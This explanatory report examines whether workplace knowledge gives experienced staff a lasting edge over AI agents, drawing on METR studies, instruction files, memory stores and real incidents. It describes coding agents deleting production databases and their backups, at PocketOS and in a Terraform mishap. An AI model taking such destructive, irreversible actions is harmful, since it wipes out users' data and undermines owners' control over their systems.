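# Is Holding Operational Context a Durable Human Advantage over AI Agents?

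## What is operational context, and what would make it a durable advantage?

Operational context is the knowledge of what an organisation is running now, how its systems fit together, and how and why it came to work as it does. People pick it up over years in a job, learning things like which of two similar databases the customers actually use, why an odd rule exists, and whose approval counts. An AI agent given the same task usually starts without this knowledge, so experienced staff have an advantage even over agents that work faster and match their technical skill. Whether that advantage will last is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what "last" means.

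### Agents and the systems they work on

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes many steps on its own to complete a task. A language model by itself only produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory, and writing code that connects these to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in its definition that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes along the way, and works "with little to no human oversight". Anthropic says on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model, which it calls its most capable for technical work, ran loosely defined engineering work for days in the company's own tests and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents.

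Everything a model takes into account at a given moment has to fit in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used to train the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens (word fragments) with about 500 pages and lists several models with a window of a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages. Even a modest company's records run well past that, and accuracy and recall fall as text accumulates in the window, so a person or a program has to choose what goes in.

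An agent's context window empties when a session ends. Agent memory is any means of carrying what the agent learned into later sessions. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes a simple kind, in which the model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next.

Tool access means the systems an agent can read or change, and the permissions it has there. It matters most for production systems, which real users depend on, because a mistake there does more harm than one in a test copy. In April 2026, a coding agent that had misinterpreted a routine task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with every backup. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

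An agent in an unfamiliar company resembles a skilled newcomer, and *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) argues that the likeness is structural, not just metaphorical. Both guess at conventions, break rules nobody told them about, and take up senior engineers' time with corrections, though the newcomer does this over weeks and months and the agent within a single session. The likeness also suggests measuring the value of context by comparing a high-context worker, who already knows the project well, with a low-context worker, who is equally skilled but new to it. Some people call the knowledge that separates these two workers "situational awareness". Here the term means knowing the workplace, not a model's knowledge that it is being tested, an ability that a press release carried by the news agency AAP attributes to some current models.

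### Deployment state, infrastructure and history

Deployment state is which versions, settings and data are live at a given moment, and who depends on them. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, describes losing track of his. He managed his servers in Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that builds and removes infrastructure from a written description and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. He had left that file on his old computer, so when his agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform from the new one, the program had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the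 current state file with the old one, and had Terraform destroy everything listed in it, which was the live course platform. This deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it a day later.

The agent showed better judgment than Grigorev when it advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent could apply general good practice, but neither it nor Grigorev was keeping track that evening of which file described the live system.

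Infrastructure, as a part of operational context, is how the systems fit together: what contains what, what feeds what, and what an instruction will affect. In April 2022 the software company Atlassian set out to delete one obsolete app from its customers' sites, each of which contains all the products that a customer has. The team that wanted the deletion, working without an AI agent, supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app, and the deletion interface accepted either kind without a warning. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get everything back. Colleagues had reviewed the script, but Atlassian (2022) admitted that they checked only which interface it called and how, not the identifiers. A trial run on the test copy could not have exposed the mistake, because those identifiers did not exist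 there.

Organisational history is the record of why things are as they are, and it often exists only in people's heads. One of Meta's data pipelines contains dozens of values labelled "deprecated", which to a programmer means obsolete and probably due for removal. But programmers must never remove them, because compatibility with existing data depends on them. Meta (2026) found that agents without this sort of knowledge guessed, explored and guessed again, and often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

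Sometimes no one in an organisation has the relevant knowledge. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million on them. A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), no one at Knight realised that the eighth server was different. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but staff did not generally read such messages. An agent with access to those e-mails might have been better informed that morning than anyone at the firm.

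### A database that looks unused

In a hypothetical case, an insurance company has a database named claims_old that costs a few hundred pounds a month, and an IT manager asks an agent to delete it.

The code suggests that claims_old can be deleted. The agent searches the company's programs and finds none that reads from it or writes to it. According to a four-year-old comment, a newer database has replaced it and someone should remove it after the changeover.

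The live system is mostly consistent with this. The connection log covers the last 90 days and shows only the nightly backup. One finance department account still has permission to read the data but hasn't logged in during that period. It may be a leftover or it may be used rarely, and the log is too short to tell which. There is also a small discrepancy in the records, since the equipment register marks claims_old as retired while the budget lists it as active.

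A colleague who has worked there for eleven years knows two more things. Every February, someone in finance copies figures from claims_old into a return for the regulator, using a spreadsheet on a desktop computer, so this use doesn't appear in any program. And during a dispute with a former supplier, the head of legal asked by phone that nobody delete anything from that period until the dispute was over. The head of legal therefore has to agree to the IT manager's request, even if the organisation chart implies that the request is enough.

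Microsoft once faced the same problem on a large scale. Its engineers had no good inventory of their servers and did not always know who owned one, so they ran "scream tests", switching off machines that seemed idle and waiting for complaints. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* reports that about 15% of the machines had no users, more than the engineers had expected. The engineers also found machines that ran all year although people needed them for only a few days a month or in certain busy seasons. A scream test has the advantage that engineers can switch the machine back on. It would still have failed with claims_old if engineers had run it in June, heard nothing, and deleted the database in July.

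### Four conditions of a fact

Whether a fact is recorded, and in what form, matters more to an agent than which part of operational context it belongs to. The facts about claims_old fall into four groups on this basis.

| Condition | In the database example | What would bring the fact to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded and readable by the agent | No current program uses the database | A search |
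| Recorded but closed to the agent | The finance department's spreadsheet | Permission to open it |
| Recorded in conflicting versions | "Retired" in the register, "active" in the budget | A rule about which record counts |
| Never recorded | The head of legal's request by phone | Someone who remembers it, or traces left elsewhere |

Grigorev's state file went through two of these conditions in one evening. While it was on the old computer, the agent couldn't access it. Once it was on the new one, there were two versions, and the wrong one was used.

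Conflicting versions are common in ordinary business data too. In *Context is Key* (INFORMS, 2026), Mohan Krishna Mannava, a data analytics manager, points out that "revenue" can mean different things in different systems and that end-of-quarter figures take time to settle. Staff know this and allow for it, but an agent has to be told. (Mannava uses "operational context" more narrowly, for signals about whether data is reliable.) The article is an opinion piece that relies on surveys by software vendors, so its wider claim that most agent failures in production come from data rather than AI deserves some caution. Companies deal with such conflicts by naming a system of record, the system whose entry counts when records conflict, but that choice may itself be unwritten.

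Agents can sometimes work out facts that nobody recorded. Meta set more than 50 specialised agents to read all of the more than 4,100 files in its pipeline and answer five questions about each module, including what tends to break and what knowledge was buried in code comments. They documented more than 50 patterns that, by Meta's account, no one had written down before. One was a temporary field name that one stage of the pipeline produces and a later stage changes. These facts were hidden, meaning that no document stated them but other records implied them. The phone call from the head of legal may have left no such trace. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but haven't put it into words or can't, or distributed, meaning that many people each hold a piece but nobody has the whole.

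A fact's condition can change. If the long-serving colleague notes the phone call in the register, the fact becomes readable. If the company later settles the dispute and nobody updates the register, the note becomes misleading. Meta's engineers consider such stale notes worse than none.

### What "durable" could mean

In the strictest sense, a durable advantage is one that would last however much models improved. Bakal correctly claims that no amount of further training on public text will supply facts that are private to an organisation, but this leaves open what a model could do once it had those facts. A better model still couldn't deduce what was said in a phone call that left no trace, but it could ask the head of legal. If asking is enough, people remain necessary as sources without being better at the task. Evidence for a lasting advantage would be agents that have the same records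 and permissions as a long-serving colleague, are free to ask questions, and still fail where the colleague succeeds, with each new generation of models failing about as often as the last.

The advantage could also be a lag, with agents catching up on old facts while new ones keep arising indefinitely. If so, agents should match insiders on how things stood a year ago but do worse on what changed last week, and the gap should be widest in workplaces that change fastest. There are hints of this. Meta's system rechecks its notes every few weeks, and the company is looking into whether it can also detect new unwritten knowledge as it forms. Microsoft's engineers thought their clean-up would be "a one-time event" and now repeat the review every six months. But people lag too, as Knight's staff did, and a lag favours them only if they hear of changes before the agents do. That seems likely while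 people settle things in meetings and by phone, but much less likely where agents make the changes themselves.

On the most modest reading, agents only lack access for now. One can test this by giving the same model more permissions or better notes and seeing whether it catches up. Microsoft's experience suggests it would, since 98% of its IT resources now run in its own cloud, where automated queries do much of what the scream test used to do. Meta's experience partly supports this reading too. With the new notes, agents used about 40% fewer tool calls per task, but Meta tried only six tasks, calls the result preliminary, and measured effort, not accuracy. Bakal also argues that the bottleneck is how organisations arrange their knowledge, not what models can do. However, he is promoting his own framework, and his main evidence is a survey in which 67 engineers at Yahoo reported saving 2.6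 hours a week on average. The survey shows that engineers liked the system, but it doesn't compare an agent with good notes to a veteran.

"Temporary" may also be optimistic, because owners grant access and can withdraw it. After his accident, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, which fixed the original problem, but he also stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands.

All three readings could be right about different facts in the same company. The agent needs only permission to read the finance spreadsheet, but it will fall behind again after next month's phone call. To find out how much of the advantage each reading explains, an experimenter would have to change the permissions, the age of the facts, and the model one at a time. A company that compares this year's agent with last year's has usually changed all three at once.

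## How much does familiarity with a project help people?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed two groups of people on the same small programming jobs. The people who maintained the code finished in 5 to 20 minutes. Outside contractors, who were experienced programmers but new to this code, took 69 to 113 minutes, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long. This directly measures the gap between high-context and low-context workers, but it covers only four jobs. METR ran the comparison to check its main measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which connects the result to agents.

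### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of tasks it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long they take people. The agent usually takes much less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work unattended for two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.

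METR first established how long each task takes people. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. (It used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.) Agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt, which METR counted as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

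P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the fitting procedure picks the h and β that best fit the curve to the agent's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how fast success drops off as tasks get longer. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, h was 110 minutes. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the factor for o3 was five, β is about 0.86, and the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 20% on a task of about nine hours.

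These probabilities average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. At the time, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length must make some of these tasks harder for it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI. One reason may be that people spend much of a short task settling in. In the recordings Kwa and colleagues watched, people spent 25% to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

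### Five issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues designed their tasks to need little context. But in ordinary work, someone who maintains a program may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, and know where in the code to look and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. To see how agents did on work that draws on such knowledge, METR took five recent issues (faults to fix or changes to make) from one of its internal code repositories. One issue contained two separate jobs, so there were six jobs in all. METR has contractors' times for four of the six.

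The repository's maintainers then scored the solutions as they would any colleague's. A score of 1 meant that they could merge the work (add it to the project) as it stood, 0.25 meant that it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant that someone would have to rework it fundamentally.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Best agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stopped with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 0.88 |
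| Change a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0 |
| One half of the two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1.00 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.02 |

The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The clearest example is the comments job, which was the simplest one for the maintainers but which no agent completed in about 30 runs. An agent with o1's horizon of 39 minutes should complete most five-minute tasks but often fail at a 93-minute one.

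Four comparisons from one repository can show little more than that the effect is sometimes large. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the job. Another handed in work that still needed changes, so the true ratio for the statistical procedure is probably higher than 5.5. Three of the four maintainer times were five minutes, and dividing by such a short time produces large ratios.

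A ratio may also be the wrong way to express the effect. The extra time was similar in all four cases, between 64 and 93 minutes, perhaps because newcomers need an hour or so to find their way around, however long the job is. If so, familiarity matters much more for a five-minute job than for a long one. For example, the other half of the two-part issue took a maintainer 235 minutes. A contractor who needed 80 minutes more would have taken only a third longer, but METR has no contractor's time for that job.

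Another small check in the same paper fits the idea that being new to a project adds a fixed amount of time to a task. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software, includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. For two tasks estimated at one to four hours, they needed two to three hours, which is within the estimates. The check covers only six tasks, and the estimates are guesses rather than measured times. Long projects may also require context that people can't learn from an hour with the code, such as whose approval counts.

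Part of the contractors' delay came from gaps in general knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the project. Some didn't know DVC, a tool the repository relied on, or had to remind themselves how bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique, worked. The agents knew both but struggled with the larger context of the code. So the contractors and the agents may have got similar results for different reasons, and the 5-to-18-times figure partly reflects a lack of general knowledge that agents already have.

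Motivation could also explain some of the difference. The maintainers were repairing something they used, while the contractors were doing a paid exercise. On METR's main tasks, the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to other work. When Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon method to the contractors themselves, they got a horizon of about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low. METR was paying the contractors for up to eight hours per task.

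### Why a horizon describes a new hire

METR times people who are new to the work, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It adds that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

Even the comparison with a new hire is generous to agents in one respect. A new hire can ask colleagues questions, but one of the method's main authors points out that none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. A horizon therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would think to call the head of legal before deleting a database.

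*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* goes further and argues that METR is measuring the wrong thing. Most software development requires a lot of context, so to estimate when agents could take over programming jobs, researchers should compare agents with people who know the project, on tasks that require this knowledge. METR could have given its contractors more context, but it chose tasks that need little of it instead.

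This is a fair criticism of the time horizon as a guide to jobs. But if METR compared agents only with insiders, a poor result could mean that the agents lacked either ability or information. A test that leaves out familiarity helps to separate the two. If agents match skilled newcomers but do worse than insiders, context is a likely explanation. METR's small repository experiment is useful because it timed both newcomers and insiders.

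### Current horizons

METR's time horizon estimates have grown quickly and become more uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, mostly because the tasks had changed. It estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the specific number literally.

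In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length, including many that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR (2026) noted in March that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. It also calculated that using other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

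A few tasks can distort even the shorter horizon estimates. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of more than an hour. METR estimated 59 minutes because the model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the whole curve down.

METR's time horizons also depend on which people are timed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between the people timed would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. On the short jobs in METR's repository, the difference between newcomers and insiders was far greater than 2.3. If METR had timed insiders throughout, its horizons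 for the earlier models would probably have been much shorter.

METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By task length, the best agents are far ahead of those METR tried on its own repository.

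Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he estimates from models' scores on another index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These are a commentator's own calculations, and he attributes the difference to real work being messier, which can involve more than missing context.

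In 2025, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features such as novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while they thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional feature lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness therefore seems to delay agents' progress more than limit it, at least within the modest range of messiness that METR could test.

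### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR also tested how AI tools affect developers who know a project well. It had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. Developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

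METR thought familiarity was one of the likely causes of the slowdown. AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well, and it lacked the unwritten project knowledge they relied on. However, METR randomised access to AI, not familiarity. A developer who knows exactly what to change may finish so quickly that even a well-informed assistant could save little time.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concludes from a follow-up study that more recent models materially speed developers up instead of slowing them down. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable for measuring by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it by hand. This removed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the real speed-up was probably larger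 than the raw data suggest. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each hard to interpret.

The developers in these trials knew their projects and could pass on what they knew through their instructions and corrections. A more capable model can make such developers faster without having any more context about the project than its predecessor had, so the results don't show that the agents had caught up on context. The follow-up does show that an insider's familiarity no longer makes AI a hindrance, but not that AI could do without the insider.

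### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

In August 2025 METR gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no developer to help. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged none fit to merge.

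Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four fit to merge. For all 15, the average was 42 minutes, about half the time the original work took. These estimates are rough because METR's reviewers had not written the original code.

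Private knowledge explains little of this gap. Contributors to both projects hold their discussions in public, and METR checked every task and believed that none required information the agent couldn't get. The agent's work wasn't thorough enough and didn't meet the unusually high standards of these two mature projects.

Still, context and skill are hard to separate. METR suggests that instructions written for the particular project, with good examples, might close some of the gap. If they did, the agent could already meet the standards but couldn't tell which of the many available facts mattered, something an experienced maintainer knows without looking. Kwa and colleagues saw a related weakness in the models of that period, which often failed to look for context within reach. When a task came with a manual for an unfamiliar interface, agents typically guessed at the commands and opened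 the manual only after an error.

Evidence suggests that later models have the same problem. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's automated tests would not be merged into the projects.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks without automatic marking that METR added in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. Context could well have mattered there, because a METR employee knows what colleagues have already tried and what they still need. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Knowledge of a workplace seems unlikely to help with that, so the second result suggests a shortage of judgment that better access to records would not fix. The first result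 is harder to interpret without knowing how skilled outsiders would have done. If their evaluations had been useless to METR too, being new to the organisation would explain the models' failure better than being machines would.

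## How do agents acquire and keep the context of a workplace?

A language model doesn't learn from use, because its weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed while people use it. A fact about a workplace can reach an agent in four main ways. Someone can write the fact into instructions that the agent's software loads at the start of every session, the agent can look it up in a live system, the software can keep notes from earlier sessions, or a developer can train the model further on the organisation's data.

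A hypothetical example helps to compare them. In early October, an engineer remarks that nobody should restart the billing service on the last day of the month, because it is calculating invoices then and a restart makes it bill some customers twice. On 30 November, someone asks an agent to install a security update on the billing server, without mentioning that the update ends with a restart.

### Instructions and project files

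The most direct way to pass the remark on is to add a line to a project instruction file. This is a plain text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers keep alongside their code for agents to read. One example in *Agent READMEs* (2025), from a bioinformatics library, has 21 lines on running commands, code style and the directory structure. When a session starts, the agent's software copies the file into the context window ahead of the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a preamble stating that these instructions override the model's default behaviour, as Xu and Wu explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that several load a subfolder's instruction file only when they open something in that folder.

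On 30 November the agent therefore has the rule without having to look for it. It still has to realise that the update involves a restart and that today is the last day of the month. The line also takes up room in every session, including those unrelated to billing, and someone has to think to write it down. Bakal cites a survey of 2,303 such files in which only 14.5% specified security or governance constraints, so rules about what an agent must not do may often be missing.

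An agent can read an instruction in a file and restart the service anyway. To make this less likely, an engineer can write a small program that runs before each of the agent's commands and blocks a restart of the billing service on the last day of the month. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes using both written rules and automatic checks in a repository that three agent tools edit daily. The repository holds the author's job applications, language study and personal deadlines. The paper cites ContextCov, a system that raised agents' compliance with project instructions from 67% to 88% by converting the instructions into automatic checks. But a check covers only what its writer foresaw, and the one that blocks billing restarts might not stop an agent from rebooting the whole server.

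Bakal's framework, Knowledge Activation, puts the advice and the check in one package. A package for restarting the billing service would contain the purpose, the steps, the tools to use, metadata, the constraints (including the rule about the last day of the month and who can grant an exception), what to do next, and a script that tests whether the agent has complied. The agent loads the package only when a task calls for it. This saves room in the context window, but the agent or its software has to recognise when the package is needed. Yahoo has deployed 87 such packages, which the engineers in Bakal's survey rated.

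### Tests of project files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents write working code. They collected 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, which averaged 641 words. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no such files. Four agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tried every task without a file and with one generated by an agent. The agents also tried the 138 new tasks with the developers' file. Automated tests checked whether the code worked.

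The developers' files raised success rates by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered success rates by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones, which chance could also easily explain. Costs rose more clearly, by 20% to 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files, because agents ran more tests and read more of the code. Bakal overstates these results by citing the study as showing that instruction files reduce success.

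The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never when no file did. But descriptions of a project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant code any sooner, presumably because searching was just as fast.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with somewhat newer models. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of pages they could open when they wanted. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of its attempts with no file and 56% with either the whole file or the pages. Codex succeeded in 59% with no file, 57% with the whole file, and 53% with the pages. The study is too small to settle much. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57%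 chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. The most useful part is the analysis of near misses, where the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one task, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and tried again.

These results can be reconciled with the maintainers' large lead over newcomers in METR's repository, because both studies of project files measure whether code passes its tests. An agent can learn most of what it needs to pass them by reading the code, which it does much faster than a contractor. But the rule about the billing service isn't in the code, and no test fails when an agent breaks it.

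Khatri did find one hint that files help with facts of this kind. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt on average, compared with 3.7 without the warning, and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such improvement.

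Files might also improve code in ways that tests miss. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects for which agents were the first AI tool. After they adopted agents, code complexity rose by 53% in projects where developers had committed no instructions or other configuration for AI tools, and by 27% in projects where they had. The study wasn't randomized, though, and teams that write instructions for agents may be more careful in general.

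### Live queries

An agent can also look up a fact when needed. A common way to connect agents to company systems is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A company using MCP runs a small program, called a server, for each system it wants to make available, such as its ticket system. At the start of a session, the server sends a list describing the operations it offers, and the agent's software puts this list in the context window. To use an operation, the model writes a request with the operation's name and inputs. The server carries out the request, within the permissions the company has given it, and returns the result as text.

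Lists of operations and long results fill the context window, and every call takes time. An agent can save room by writing a short program that makes hundreds of queries and prints only the answer. For instance, it could compare the billing server's restart log with a calendar and find that in three years nobody has restarted the service on the last day of a month. The agent would then have a good reason to ask someone before restarting it on that day.

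*Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG, and the MCP* (Papapanagiotou, 2025) describes a system of this kind used in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping production systems running and repairing them when they fail. The SRE team used MCP to give a model current logs, configurations and tickets, and added a search over past incidents and written procedures. Papapanagiotou reports that problems took less time to resolve, but the talk's abstract gives no figures.

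Live queries are the best of the four channels for deployment state, because nobody has to keep a copy up to date. They are much weaker for the engineer's remark. If the remark was in a chat channel that the agent can read, a search for "billing restart" would find it, but the agent would have little reason to search, because the server looks healthy and the restart command is available. Bakal points out that tool descriptions cover what a tool does and how to call it, but not when to use it or what the organisation forbids. If the agent looks for guidance only after an error, as METR's agents often did in 2025, the first error here would be the duplicate invoices.

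Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, argue that agents also have trouble keeping context when a company's facts sit in separate systems. A sales decision may depend on a customer's latest reply, the stage of the deal, the payment history, the sales procedure and the pricing rules, and an agent that gets these as separate fields has to piece them together again at every step. They propose that companies compile such facts into linked text pages that both staff and agents read, while the accounting software and similar programs remain the systems of record. By their estimate, the pages for a company of 50 people with a few hundred customers would fit in one context window. This is a position paper that does not test the proposal, and it cites an experiment in which the file format made no significant difference to accuracy on single tasks. Compiled pages can also go out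 of date, a problem that querying the systems directly avoids.

### Notes and memory stores

With a memory store, the agent's software saves information so the engineer doesn't have to write it down. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes how one such program, Mem0, works. A model extracts facts that seem important from each exchange. In a second call, the model compares each fact with similar ones already in the store, then adds it, updates an old entry or deletes one. In later sessions, the software searches the store for entries close in meaning to the current request and copies them into the context window.

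Suppose the engineer made the remark to the agent itself in October, while they were working on something else. The model might not extract the fact. *Agent Zero Memory*, which proposes a rival system, points out that anything the model leaves out at this stage is permanently lost, since later searches don't cover the original conversation. The model might also save a shorter version, such as "avoid restarting billing at month end", without the reason or the exact day. Then, on 30 November, the search starts from a request about a security update, so notes on earlier security updates may rank above this one. An agent that realises the update needs a restart, and searches again, is much more likely to find it. All this assumes that the agent installing the update shares a store with the one that heard the remark.

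*Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that consolidate and rewrite what their products have stored about a user, to keep it current. None of the three has released a benchmark or a description of the method, so outsiders can't tell how often the rewriting loses or distorts information. *PACMI* (2026) cites evidence that repeated rewriting by a model can introduce errors.

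### Further training

Further training, or fine-tuning, puts a fact into the model's weights. A developer turns the organisation's records into training examples, and training on them adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely. Seeing a sentence once usually has little effect, so to teach the model the billing rule, a developer would write it in many forms, including sample tasks in which the right action is to wait until the next day. If this worked, the agent would postpone the 30 November restart without needing a note, and the rule would take up no room in the context window.

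Training is better suited to habits than to single facts. It can use examples to teach a house style, or the usual way of handling a type of complaint, even when nobody has managed to write down the rules. But engineers can't read, correct or delete what the model has learned as they could a line in a document. The company has to repeat the training when it switches to a new model, and training on new material can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to keep training a model on new experience without this damage. It would make an agent much more like an employee who learns on the job, and some forecasters expect slow progress on it to delay automation.

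For now, lessons tend to be stored in separate places. Larsen and Moghaddam describe companies that keep corrections made during a task in an agent's memory, learned skills in a fine-tuned model or a collection of prompts, and policy decisions in meeting notes. A correction recorded in one of these places may never reach the others.

### Recalling a stated fact

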